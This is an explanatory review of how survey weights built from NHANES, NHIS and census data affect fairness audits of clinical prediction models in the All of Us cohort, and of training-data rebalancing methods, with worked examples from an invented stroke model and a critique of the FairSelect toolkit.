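*Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting* (Kambara, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) provides weights that any registered All of Us researcher can use. Its reference sample is 16,639 people aged 18 to 79 from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). Ten variables appear in both sources: age, sex at birth, race and ethnicity, birthplace, education, marital status, health insurance, smoking, drinking and self-rated health.

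| | NHANES | All of Us |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–39 | 39.6% | 22.3% |
| Aged 60–79 | 26.0% | 43.7% |
| Female | 51.3% | 63.4% |
| College graduate | 32.6% | 46.2% |
| No health insurance | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Fair or poor health | 17.4% | 23.0% |

They fitted a logistic regression that predicts membership of All of Us from the ten variables and every two-way interaction between them. A LASSO penalty removed the terms that contributed little. Each participant received the weight (1 − P) / P. The last step multiplied the weights in each of 40 cells, defined by age, sex and race, by whatever number made the cell's total agree with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey:

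new wᵢ = wᵢ × N_h / Σ wⱼ

where the sum runs over everyone in cell h.

To test the weights, Kambara and colleagues measured how strongly pairs of answers to different questions were associated, such as very good health and drinking at least twice a week, and compared these associations with the same ones in NHANES. The R² between the two sets was 0.74 without weights and 0.96 with them.

That is a weak test, because it uses the same ten variables as the weights. The participation model already included their two-way interactions, so the weights were bound to bring the pairwise associations closer. The result does not show whether the weights would also correct a stroke rate or a model's sensitivity.

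The weights cover 310,533 people, 75% of the release. The rest had missing answers or fell outside the age range, and people who skip survey questions differ from those who answer them. In NHANES, the reference survey, only 51.0% of the people selected for the 2017–2020 round gave an interview, and 34.6% did so in 2021–2023. Any nonresponse bias that the NHANES weights don't correct for carries over to the All of Us weights.

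The first version of the preprint, from 2024, included a harder test. It used nine variables, without self-rated health, and compared the prevalence of 15 categories of disease with national estimates from the Global Burden of Disease study. Eleven categories were more common in All of Us than in the country. Weighting brought their prevalence closer to the national figures, but nine categories were still too common. The results for type 2 diabetes were as follows:

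| Prevalence of type 2 diabetes | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| All participants (national estimate 16.1%) | 23.2% | 19.7% |
| African ancestry | 30.0% | 23.8% |
| European ancestry | 18.9% | 17.8% |
| Gap between ancestries | 11.1 points | 6.0 points |

Weighting removed about half of the excess diabetes and nearly half of the gap between ancestries. The rest of the excess presumably reflects something the nine variables miss, such as recruitment through clinics. The April 2025 revision omits this comparison and changes the description of the weights' effect on demographic and lifestyle biases from "eliminated" to "reduced".

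### Raking to the National Health Interview Survey

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Weighting the United States All of Us Research Program data*, used raking to weight 100,391 participants to match the 2020 National Health Interview Survey (NHIS), a government survey of 35,399 adults. They matched on age, sex, race and ethnicity, region, household income and home ownership. Raking reduced the average difference between the cohort's demographic percentages and the survey's from 6.69 to 3.21 percentage points.

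Raking matches the sample to the population on the six chosen variables, so the remaining 3.21 points come from variables it did not match. Education has the largest gap of these. College graduates made up 66.7% of the sample before raking and 65.6% after, compared with 29.8% of the country.

The average gap for six health variables, none of them used in the raking, fell only from 6.25 points to 5.07.

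| | NHIS | Unweighted | Raked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 31.2% | 32.2% | 29.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Diabetes | 9.3% | 11.7% | 11.0% |
| Alcohol use | 86.6% | 95.7% | 94.2% |
| Ever smoked | 16.1% | 35.1% | 30.1% |
| Health insurance | 88.9% | 94.8% | 93.3% |

Raking moved the hypertension and coronary artery disease estimates further from the national figures. Smoking accounts for about 70% of the total improvement, and its benchmark looks wrong. In the NHANES data that Kambara and colleagues used, 39.7% of adults had ever smoked, more than twice the 16.1% benchmark. If the NHANES figure is right, raking moved the smoking estimate away from the true value. Without smoking, raking reduces the average gap only from 3.7 points to 3.3.

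### Weighting in three biobanks

Salvatore, Kundu and colleagues (2024), in *To weight or not to weight?*, compared weighted and unweighted results in All of Us, UK Biobank and the Michigan Genomics Initiative, which mainly recruits patients having a procedure under anaesthesia. They weighted the two American cohorts to the 2019 NHIS and used existing weights for UK Biobank. For each of about 2,000 diagnoses, they divided the weighted prevalence by the unweighted prevalence. The median ratio was 0.82 in All of Us, 0.61 in the Michigan cohort and 1.06 in UK Biobank. These ratios make sense, since the American cohorts recruit many patients and UK Biobank attracted healthy volunteers.

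The weighted figures for All of Us were still far from those in NHIS. Diabetes fell from 23.0% to 18.7%, compared with 8.0% in NHIS, and depression fell from 25.7% to 23.8%, compared with 7.0%. Part of the difference comes from how the conditions were measured, which weighting cannot correct. The study counted anyone with at least one matching diagnosis code in their record, while NHIS asks people about their health.

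The weighted cohort also missed some of its targets. Asian people make up 5.9% of adults in NHIS, but weighting raised their share of All of Us only from 2.7% to 2.9%. The Hispanic share moved further from its 16.5% target, falling from 18.9% to 13.5%. Salvatore and colleagues capped the most extreme weights, which may explain some of the mismatch. An auditor should check the weighted totals before relying on any weights.

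Associations were less predictable than prevalence. Women are less likely than men to get colorectal cancer, with an odds ratio of 0.66 to 0.76 in national statistics.

| Odds ratio, women and men | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| All of Us | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Michigan Genomics Initiative | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| UK Biobank | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Weighting helped in Michigan and changed little in UK Biobank. In All of Us, it moved the estimate further from the benchmark and made the confidence interval 2.3 times as wide on the log scale. Salvatore and colleagues think the difference between the sexes varies by race in that cohort, and they recommend analysing each racial group separately. They also advise building weights for the outcome under study, and say the achievable goal is to reduce selection bias, not remove it.

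### Testing weights on variables left out of them

The best test of weighting comes from UK Biobank. In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) used a 5% sample of the 2011 census, which had a 95% response rate. To represent the people UK Biobank had invited, they limited the sample to people of eligible age who lived near one of the 22 assessment centres. Their participation model used 4,820 predictors, most of them interactions.

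Volunteering distorted all 21 associations checked in UK Biobank and reversed the direction of some. For example, participants born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger participants to report poor health, but in the census the older group was about 5 percentage points more likely to do so. Weighting removed an average of 87% of the bias in associations between yes-or-no variables.

van Alten and colleagues then repeated the exercise for each association after leaving both of its variables out of the participation model. The weights still removed about 69% of the bias. This figure is a better guide to what an auditor can expect, because a clinical outcome is never among the variables in a census. Even so, it may be optimistic for All of Us. The left-out variables, such as employment and health, are closely related to those that remained, and no American survey in these studies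 has a response rate near 95%.

### What weights do to a fairness audit

A weighted audit calculates the sensitivity for group g as

Σ wᵢDᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where both sums run over the people in the group who had the event, and Dᵢ is 1 if the model flagged person i and 0 if it did not. If everyone in the group has the same weight, that weight appears in both sums and cancels. The table applies weights of 0.5 and 3 to the two groups in the invented stroke model.

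| | Strokes | Flagged | Sensitivity | Weight | Weighted strokes | Weighted flagged | Weighted sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.5 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Group B | 20 | 9 | 45% | 3 | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| Everyone | 120 | 69 | 57.5% | | 110 | 57 | 51.8% |

The overall sensitivity changes, but the 15-point gap between the groups does not. The weights also cancel out of each group's false positive rate, positive predictive value, calibration and AUROC. An auditor who weights All of Us to match the census on race alone will therefore get the same race-specific results with or without the weights.

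Weights that differ within a group can change the group's results. Suppose 14 of the 20 strokes in group B were in people aged 60 or over and 6 were in younger people, and the model flagged 8 of the 14 and 1 of the 6. Matching All of Us to NHANES on age alone would give people aged 60 to 79 a weight of about 0.6 and younger people about 1.3.

| Group B | Strokes | Flagged | Weight | Weighted strokes | Weighted flagged |
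|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 14 | 8 | 0.6 | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| Under 60 | 6 | 1 | 1.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| All ages | 20 | 9 | | 16.2 | 6.1 |

Reweighting lowers the model's estimated sensitivity in group B from 45% to 38%. If the model detects strokes equally well at every age in group A, its sensitivity there stays at 60% and the gap widens from 15 points to 22. Group B's estimate changed because both the weights and the model's sensitivity varied with age. If only one had varied, the estimate would have stayed the same.

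The auditor also has to choose the right population to match. National weights suit a model that doctors will use across the country. A hospital whose patients are older and sicker than average may resemble the unweighted cohort more than the weighted one, so national weights could make the audit less relevant to it.

Weighting groups to match each other can also help explain a gap between them. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) compares each group with the whole population after weighting the population to have that group's mix of characteristics. The same idea can be applied to the two groups in the stroke model, where 20% of patients in group A are in the high-risk band, compared with 15% in group B. Weighting group A to have group B's mix of risk bands lowers its sensitivity from 60%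 to 52%. About 8 points of the 15-point gap therefore come from the mix of patients. The other 7 come from group B having more strokes in the lower bands than the model predicted.

This method cannot always distinguish a performance gap caused by the mix of patients in each group from one caused by a bad model. Suppose a model does not use group membership and fits poorly for a certain kind of patient, perhaps because the training data included few of them. If most of those patients belong to one group, weighting on their characteristics will make the gap disappear, even though a better model would have served them better.

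### Effective sample size

Uneven weights make an estimate less precise because a few people carry much of the total. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

If 800 people have a weight of 0.5 and 200 have a weight of 3, the weights add up to 400 + 600 = 1,000 and the squared weights add up to 200 + 1,800 = 2,000. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,000, or 500. The standard error is about 1.4 times as large as it would be with 1,000 equally weighted people.

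The loss can be large. van Alten and colleagues found that UK Biobank's 491,268 participants gave the same precision as about 157,000 representative people, or 32% as many. In the raking study, matching education alone would have required a weight of 6.5 for each of the 1,784 people who had not finished high school and 0.45 for each college graduate. This would have reduced the effective sample size to about 44% of the original.

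For sensitivity, the auditor should apply the formula separately in each group, using only people who had the event. Uneven weights within a group reduce precision, but multiplying every weight in the group by the same number does not change the result.

Reweighting usually reduces precision most in the smallest groups, because a group that recruiters struggled to reach tends to have a few members with very large weights. The representation ratio of about 0.31 for Asian men aged 20 to 44 implies a weight of about 3.2. If two of the roughly 10 Asian patients who bled on antidepressants were such men and the other eight had a weight of 1, the effective number of events would fall from 10 to 7.3. Flagging one more of the young men would then raise the group's sensitivity by 22 percentage points, compared with 10 without weights.

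The estimated weights are also less reliable for small groups. The NHANES sample included only 1,560 Asian people, spread across every age, sex and level of education. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) warns that weighted estimates of true and false positive rates can perform poorly when the model used to calculate the weights is badly estimated.

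In the diabetes analysis, the 2024 version of the All of Us weights reduced the effective sample size from 66,236 to 35,225 (53% of the original) for participants of European ancestry and from 21,619 to 9,217 (43%) for participants of African ancestry. Individual weights ranged from 0.01 to 28.74, so the participant with the largest weight counted as much as 2,874 participants with the smallest.

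Weighting can do more harm than good for a group with few events. In the earlier example, the model's true sensitivity for a group is 60%, but its sensitivity among participants from that group is 70%. Suppose the weights remove this bias completely but halve the effective number of events.

| Strokes in the group | Typical error, unweighted | Typical error, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 points | 22 points |
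| 100 | 11 points | 7 points |
| 1,000 | 10 points | 2 points |

With 10 strokes, reweighting adds more error by reducing precision than it removes by reducing bias. An auditor can cap the largest weights as a compromise, but this brings back some of the bias for the people most underrepresented in the cohort.

### Estimating performance where nobody has recorded outcomes

Weighting a cohort to match a clinic's patients is one case of a broader problem, which statisticians call transporting a performance estimate. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, assume that the auditor has patients' characteristics and outcomes from the cohort, but only characteristics from a random sample of the target population. The method depends on two assumptions:

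1. People with the same characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations.
2. Every combination of characteristics found in the target population has some chance of appearing in the cohort.

Weighting the cohort can give an accurate estimate of a clinical model's performance in the target population even if the model is not correct. In a simulation, a model's mean squared error was 45.8 in the target population. The unweighted cohort gave an estimate of 22.5, about half the true value, and the weighted cohort gave 45.8.

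Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, added a second route. The auditor uses the cohort to predict how large the model's error will be for a person with given characteristics, then averages those predictions over the target sample. They also combined the two routes:

(1/n₀) × [ Σ h(Xᵢ) over the target sample + Σ wᵢ(Lᵢ − h(Xᵢ)) over the cohort ]

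Here n₀ is the size of the target sample, h(X) is the predicted error, L is the observed error and w is the weight (1 − P) / P. If the error predictions are right, the second sum averages to zero. If the weights are right, the second sum cancels any mistakes in the predictions. Statisticians call the estimate doubly robust because only one of the two models needs to be correct. Morrison and colleagues used it to estimate how a lung cancer model built on a screening trial would perform among all Americans eligible for screening, with NHANES as the target sample. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) extends the three estimators to sensitivity and AUROC, which fairness audits usually need.

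The two routes give the same result in the earlier example of selection by risk band. The whole group had 200, 300 and 500 people in the high, medium and low bands, but the participants numbered 300, 100 and 600, so sensitivity appeared to be 80%. The first route weights the participants in these bands by 0.67, 3 and 0.83, which turns their 90, 10 and 12 strokes into 60, 30 and 10. The model flagged only the high band, so its estimated sensitivity is 60 out of 100, or 60%, which is the true value. The second route multiplies the participants' stroke rates of 30%, 10% and 2% by the known size of each band and gives the same 60, 30 and 10 strokes.

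Both methods give the wrong sensitivity if the first assumption is false. Suppose the true stroke rate in the medium band is 15% because people who avoid clinics have more strokes than their records suggest. The whole group would then have 115 strokes and the model's true sensitivity would be 52%, but both methods would still give 60%.

There are also alternatives to the first assumption. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) compares three ways of carrying a result from one population to another. One assumes that the predictive values stay the same. Another assumes that sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same. The third treats the disease as the result of several component causes and multiplies the odds of each cause by the same factor. The next table applies all three to group A of the stroke model, for a hospital where 20% of patients have a stroke instead of 10%.

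| What stays the same | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 90% | 30% |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | 60% | 49% |
| The factor by which the odds of each cause rise | 63% | 42% |

The same 1,000 patients give a sensitivity of 60% or 90% depending on the assumption, and their data do not show which assumption is right. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) gives the conditions for the middle row. If a group's event rate changes, but the model's inputs keep the same distribution among people with the event and among people without it, the group's sensitivity, false positive rate and AUROC do not change. An auditor who accepts this assumption does not need weights for those three measures.

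Developers seldom use methods like these. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,761 articles and found only 18 that proposed or applied techniques for building clinical models that carry over to new populations. Weighting can require data from the target population, which a developer may not have.

### What weights cannot correct

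Weighting changes how much each participant counts, so it cannot represent people who are absent from the cohort. All of Us does not enrol people who are in prison, for example, and the weights that Kambara and colleagues built cover people only up to age 79. Merging cells hides such absences. The release they used had no American Indian or Alaska Native participants, although the population totals include them. The final adjustment put everyone outside the four largest racial groups into one "other or multiracial" category, so multiracial and other participants presumably stand in for American Indian and Alaska Native people. The category's weighted total matches the census, but an audit would have no data on how the model performs for American Indian or Alaska Native patients.

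Weights also cannot correct for unmeasured reasons for joining. None of the ten NHANES variables is a diagnosis or a count of clinic visits, although both probably affect who joins All of Us and whom a clinical model flags. A health system can correct for such reasons better than All of Us can if it holds the records of patients who did not join. *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication*, a study of the biobank at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that patients who received primary care there had 8.4 times the odds of joining. With weights based on the health records, the study replicated 54% more known genetic associations.

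Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, calculate how bad a model's average error could be when the auditor has full national data for only some of the reasons for joining. They first weight the cohort on the known reasons, such as income. They then multiply each person's error by a second factor:

φ = max p(x, y | u, known reasons) / p(x, y | known reasons)

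x and y are the person's predictors and outcome, and the maximum is over the possible values u of the other reasons. For example, if disability is one of those reasons, and a certain combination of predictors and outcome is twice as common among disabled people as among everyone with the same income, errors for that combination count double. The result is an upper limit on the error in the population. In tests that included simulated selection within All of Us data, the limit was close to the true error.

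The method still needs the cohort to record every reason for joining, and it needs a national mean and variance for each. It searches the recorded variables for those that appear to affect participation, so it would miss something like distrust of researchers if no survey had asked about it.

Whether people join may also depend on the outcome itself, and the remedy then depends on how it does. Pfohl and colleagues show that a model that is accurate for each group in the cohort stays well calibrated in the population if joining depends only on the predictors or on group membership. If joining depends only on the outcome, calibration fails, but the same score still means the same risk in every group. If it depends on the outcome together with predictors or group membership, the same score can mean different risks in different groups. They conclude that comparing groups in selected data may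 be invalid unless the auditor states how the selection worked. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) tested weighted performance measures under this kind of selection, but in a simulation where the researchers set each person's chance of selection and could use it as the weight.

Finally, weighting does not correct errors in the recorded outcomes. If a stroke patient was never diagnosed and is recorded as healthy, a weight of 3 counts that patient as three healthy people. Weighting can also increase the share of strokes that go unrecorded. Uninsured people make up 12.5% of adults in NHANES and 6.8% of All of Us, so matching on insurance would nearly double their share of the weighted cohort. People who struggle to afford care have more diagnoses missing from their records. If the records contained 80% of strokes among insured people and 50% among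 uninsured people, and both groups had strokes at the same rate, weighting would raise the share of unrecorded strokes from 22% to 24%.

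## Rebalancing the data a model is trained on

The weights in an audit change the estimate but not the model. A developer can change the model by weighting or resampling the training records before fitting it. This can help when a model performs badly for a group because the training data contained too few of its members, but not when the gap is only chance error in the test set. Small groups tend to have both too few training records and more chance error in testing, because the training and test sets come from the same cohort.

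### Real gaps and measurement errors

More test patients bring the measured gap closer to the true one, while more training patients can change the true gap itself. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) splits the true gap between two groups into three parts:

true gap = | (N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁) |

N is noise, the error that the best possible model would make with the same predictors. B is bias, the error of a model that cannot represent the group's real pattern. V is variance, the error that comes from fitting the model to one sample of people instead of another. Too few training records from the group raise V. They can also raise B, because a model fitted mostly to the majority may learn the majority's pattern.

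Extra records do not reduce noise. If noise differs between two groups, no model can close the gap in their error rates on average unless it gets better information or makes extra errors for one of them. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that researchers usually can't measure noise or bias directly because they don't have the best possible model to compare with.

Developers can test whether a shortage of records is causing a model's errors. For example, a developer could train a stroke model on 200, 400 and then 800 Black patients, repeating each size with several random draws, and test every version on the same patients. Using the same test patients cancels much of the chance error when the developer compares runs. If the error for Black patients keeps falling as the number grows, more of their records would probably help. If it levels off, something else is the cause, perhaps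 missing diagnoses.

### Share and absolute number

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled a group's error as

error ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of training records from the group, n is the total from all groups, and δ is an error that no amount of data removes. The constants σ, τ, p and q vary with the task. Only more records from the group itself reduce the first term, while more records from any group reduce the second. A group's share matters only through n_g, so doubling the whole cohort at the same share reduces both terms.

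Majority records help the minority when τ is large, meaning the predictors relate to the outcome in much the same way in both groups. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to a model that detects malignant skin lesions, measuring error as 1 minus the AUROC. For patients aged 55 or over, τ was close to zero and the error was about 0.37 / n_g^0.20, where n_g is the number of training images from that group. Doubling the number of images from these patients would cut their error by 13%, and halving the error would take 32 times as many images.

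τ was large for younger patients. With 2,000 images from each age group, their fitted error is 0.056. Adding 2,000 more images of younger patients would lower it by 0.0057, and adding 2,000 of older patients instead would lower it by 0.0035, about 60% as much.

The formula also gives the training mix that minimises average error in the population. If γ_g is group g's share of the population and p is the same for every group, its best share of the training data is

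(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) / Σ (γ_h σ_h²)^(1/(p+1))

where the sum runs over all groups h. With equal σ and p = 1, a group that makes up 2% of the population should make up 12.5% of the training data, even if the developer cares only about the average patient. With p = 0.2, the figure is 3.8%.

Neither figure is a safe recruitment target. Rolf and colleagues found that the exponents differed between groups and that a range of values fitted the data. They used a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews per genre to plan a training set of 40,000. Across ten random pilots, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%.

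Later tests showed the same instability. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned models on chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, varying a group's share of the data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total fixed. They fitted straight lines instead of the power law because small changes in the data altered the power law's fits so much. The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data included none from that source.

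The difference between the pre-trained model's internal representations of the two groups predicted which groups would benefit, while a group's initial share, initial accuracy and balance of outcomes did not. This explanation may not apply to a stroke model trained from scratch on medical records.

Adding data can also make a model perform worse. In the skin dataset, one study contained only benign lesions but supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. Leaving it out raised the AUROC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. In intensive-care data, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) found that adding records did not always help subgroups, even when the new records came from the same source.

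*The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) reports an extreme case. At one hospital, the accuracy gap between subgroups fell from 33 points to 5 when researchers added data from three well-chosen hospitals, but rose to 41 when they added a mixture. With the chosen hospitals, the worst subgroup's accuracy rose from 0.583 to 0.833. These values match 7 and 10 correct predictions out of 12, so the improvement may amount to three patients.

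### Reweighting, resampling and synthetic patients

Outcome-group reweighting makes group and outcome statistically independent in the training data. A person in group a with outcome y gets the weight

w(a, y) = (n_a × n_y) / (n × n_ay)

where n_a is the number of people in the group, n_y the number with that outcome, n_ay the number with both, and n the total. In the invented stroke data, 10% of people in both groups have a stroke, so every weight is 1. The method does nothing for group B, even though it is a fifth the size of group A.

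If group B had 40 strokes instead of 20, its stroke patients would get a weight of 0.58 and group A's would get 1.17, and both groups would have a weighted stroke rate of 11.7%. These weights make sense if the extra strokes in group B only reflect how hospitals record strokes, but if group B really has more strokes, they push the model to underestimate its risk.

Importance weighting instead corrects for a group's size by giving each record the weight γ_g / α_g, where γ_g is the group's share of the target population and α_g is its share of the training data. A group that makes up 10% of the target population and 2% of the training data gets a weight of 5. Large weights make training less stable. In tests by Rolf and colleagues, weighting helped most when a group's share of the training data was very small, had little effect on two tasks that used random forests, and increased the error on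 book reviews. A well-balanced training set worked better than weighting.

Resampling copies records from the small group or discards records from the large one. Balancing the stroke development set by discarding would remove 7,159 of its 7,968 white patients and leave about 115 of its 624 strokes. Copying each Black patient about ten times keeps everyone but adds no new cases to the 58 or so strokes that Black patients in that set probably had, and a flexible model may memorise those. The developer must also set the test patients aside before copying, or the same person could end up in both the training and test sets.

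SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique) invents new patients between real ones. It takes a patient xᵢ with the rarer outcome, picks a similar patient xⱼ with the same outcome, and creates

x_new = xᵢ + u (xⱼ − xᵢ)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With u = 0.3, a 60-year-old with a blood pressure of 140 and a 70-year-old with 160 produce a 63-year-old with 146. If only the older patient has diabetes, the new one has 0.3 of a diagnosis, unless the software rounds it. All the synthetic patients lie between real ones, so ten strokes cannot show what strokes look like in other kinds of patient. The added events also make predicted risks too high unless the developer recalibrates them.

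Few studies compare these methods on the same patients. Alluhaibi describes one by Jackson, Yan and Malin in which over-sampling cut the racial gap in missed cases by 74.7% without materially changing the AUROC, while using synthetic patients cut it by 10.6%.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

A developer can also keep the model unchanged and set a separate cut-off for each group, often the one that maximises Youden's J (sensitivity minus the false positive rate).

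| Bands flagged | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High only | 60% − 15.6% = 0.444 | 45% − 11.7% = 0.333 |
| High and medium | 90% − 45.6% = 0.444 | 80% − 41.1% = 0.389 |

*Youden's J in the invented stroke model*

The two cut-offs have the same Youden's J in group A, so the software's tie-breaking rule would decide whether the model flags 60 or 90 of the group's 100 strokes. In group B the lower cut-off scores better, but the higher one would have done so if two more strokes had fallen in the high band instead of the medium one. If group A kept the higher cut-off and group B moved to the lower one, the sensitivity gap would go from 15 points against group B to 20 points in its favour, and group B's false positive rate would be about 26 points higher than group A's. Youden's J also gives one missed stroke in group A the same weight as nine false alarms, and a doctor might weigh them differently.

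Narrowing a fairness gap doesn't necessarily help any group. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* tested three remedies on models that predict who will leave opioid addiction treatment early. Group-specific cut-offs reduced the racial gap in false positive rates to between 0.6 and 3.1 points for three of four models, but left it at 19.9 points for the fourth, a neural network. In some cases the false positive rate rose for both Black and white patients while the gap shrank. The paper also describes reweighting as reducing the gap between age groups, but its figures show the gap rising for two of the four models, from 5.3 to 7.5 points and from 4.4 to 7.4.

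### Tuning a stroke model on AUROC gaps

In *Fair prediction of 2-year stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Gao and colleagues built their All of Us stroke model from the predictors in two standard clinical scores, CHADS2 and CHA2DS2-VASc. They report an AUROC above 0.80 for the model, compared with near 0.70 for the scores. They also found the model fairer than one tuned by ordinary cross-validation.

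To tune the model on a more representative set, Souligne and Subbian used the patients from Pennsylvania and Texas, about 30% of the development data. They favoured settings with small differences in AUROC between groups and then gave each group its own Youden cut-off.

That set contained at most about 58 strokes among Black patients, the total for the whole development set. At a true AUROC of 0.8, the measured racial gap would have a standard error of at least 0.04. A developer who can adjust the gap freely will stop when the measured gap is zero. If chance made the measured AUROC for Black patients 0.04 too low, the resulting model's true AUROC would be 0.04 higher for Black patients than for white patients.

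Equal AUROCs across groups may be the wrong target. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* found that two opioid prediction models had higher AUROCs for Black patients than for white patients, though the difference was significant for only one model. Black patients' risks were more spread out, which makes ranking easier. The AUROC was similar for white patients matched to them on baseline characteristics. Tuning a model to remove such a gap would make it rank one group less well than it could.

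### FairSelect

In July 2026 Souligne and colleagues published FairSelect, a toolkit that applies twelve fairness techniques alone and in combination.

| Stage | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Before fitting | Outcome-group reweighting; SMOTE; local massaging, which changes some recorded outcomes near the decision boundary |
| During fitting | Repeated refitting under a fairness limit; a separate model for each group; an ensemble trained on group-balanced samples; a penalty for predictions that depend on group; separate recalibration for each group |
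| After fitting | Repeated correction of a group's remaining errors (multiaccuracy boosting); group-specific Youden cut-offs; shifting the cut-off for groups the model serves badly (reject-option adjustment) |

The paper counts four techniques in the last row but lists only three. The fourth is probably standardising measurements within each group, since one of the test datasets covers it.

The study first tested the techniques on synthetic patients modelled on a glaucoma dataset. Each synthetic dataset contained one deliberate bias that a particular technique should correct, such as a severe shortage of one subgroup, wrong labels near the decision boundary, or measurements shifted for one group. It then tested them on the All of Us stroke cohort of 11,160 people, using seven types of model. The main measure was the equalised-odds gap across groups defined by race and gender together. This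 gap is usually the larger of the differences in sensitivity and in false positive rate between groups.

| Average change from the unmodified model | Synthetic, one technique | Synthetic, combined | Stroke, one technique | Stroke, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised-odds gap | −1.8 points | −3.3 points | +7.2 points | +16.3 points |
| Gap in share flagged | −1.5 points | −2.9 points | +6.1 points | +15.9 points |
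| AUROC | −0.001 | −0.013 | −0.011 | −0.048 |
| Accuracy | −0.4 points | −2.1 points | −1.5 points | −2.6 points |

On synthetic data the techniques mostly worked, although the effect of combining them ranged from widening the equalised-odds gap by 23 points to narrowing it by 94. On the stroke data the techniques usually made the model less fair. Only 22.3% of single techniques and 26.2% of combinations narrowed the equalised-odds gap, while 27.4% and 26.2%, respectively, narrowed the gap in the share of patients flagged.

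Souligne and colleagues nonetheless conclude that combinations gave the strongest improvements, based on the best results:

| Model | Gap before | Best combination | Gap after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 6.3 points | Reweighting, balanced ensemble | 1.4 points | 0.824, 0.813 |
| Support vector machine | 17.4 points | Reweighting, separate models | 13.8 points | 0.798, 0.759 |
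| LightGBM | 36.0 points | Local massaging, separate models, multiaccuracy boosting | 34.6 points | 0.826, 0.781 |
| Decision tree | 100 points | Reweighting, balanced ensemble, reject-option adjustment | 30.8 points | 0.653, 0.757 |

The paper reports a 36-point improvement for the support vector machine, but the change from the paper's own baseline of 17.4 points is 3.6 points.

The decision tree's 100-point gap means that it caught every stroke in one subgroup and none in another, or that it wrongly flagged every stroke-free patient in one subgroup and none in another. Either result is hard to explain unless some subgroup had very few strokes or patients in the test data.

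The random forest's small gap may not mean that it is fair either. A model that flagged nobody would be correct for 91.2% of the cohort and would have no gap, since its sensitivity would be zero in every group. The forest's accuracy was 90.7% before the changes and 90.8% after. The published results omit sensitivity, so a reader can't tell whether the forest is fair or just rarely flags anyone.

### Picking the winner on few events

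FairSelect reports no confidence intervals and did not check its winning combinations on a second test set. Some of their advantage is therefore probably luck. Write Ĝₘ for the gap that method m shows in the test data and Gₘ for the gap it would show on average in new test sets of the same size. If m* is the method with the smallest measured gap, then

E[Ĝ of m*] ≤ min Gₘ ≤ E[G of m*]

The left side holds because the smallest measured gap is never larger than any one method's measured gap. The right side holds because the selected method's true gap cannot be smaller than the smallest true gap among the methods. So the selected method's gap will tend to be larger on new data, whichever measure the developer uses and however many patients the methods share.

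The size of the effect depends on the number of events. The next table assumes that ten methods all change nothing, so true sensitivity stays at 60% in one group and 45% in the other. It gives the chance that a method appears to have cut this 15-point gap to under 5 points.

| Strokes in each group | One given method | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16% | 83% |
| 50 | 13% | 76% |
| 100 | 7% | 54% |
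| 500 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

These figures treat the ten results as independent. Methods tested on the same patients share much of their random error, so the true probabilities in the last column are lower. But a developer who uses at most one FairSelect technique per stage can choose from 107 combinations for each type of model, in addition to the twelve single techniques.

Some test sets are too small to support a meaningful choice between methods. *Reducing demographic bias in biomedical machine learning for cancer detection* tested a correction on an independent set with 68 African American patients, three of whom (4.4%) had cancer. Before the correction, the AUROC for these patients was 0.75, with an interval from 0.27 to 1.00.

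### A held-out design

A developer who wants to choose a method and report its fairness needs separate patients for training, choosing the method and the final audit. The developer should use the audit patients only once, after fixing the method, the cut-offs and the fairness measure. Gao and colleagues used a test set of this kind, with later dates and different states. It becomes less useful as others reuse the same cohort to compare methods, because each published result influences the next choice of method.

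The stroke cohort is too small for three sets. Black patients in it had perhaps 160 strokes in total, and detecting a 10-point gap takes about 290 per group. Nested cross-validation makes better use of them:

1. Divide the people into ten parts and set one aside.
2. Run the whole procedure on the other nine, including resampling, fitting every candidate, and choosing the method and cut-offs by an inner round of cross-validation.
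3. Apply the chosen model once to the part set aside, without resampling it.
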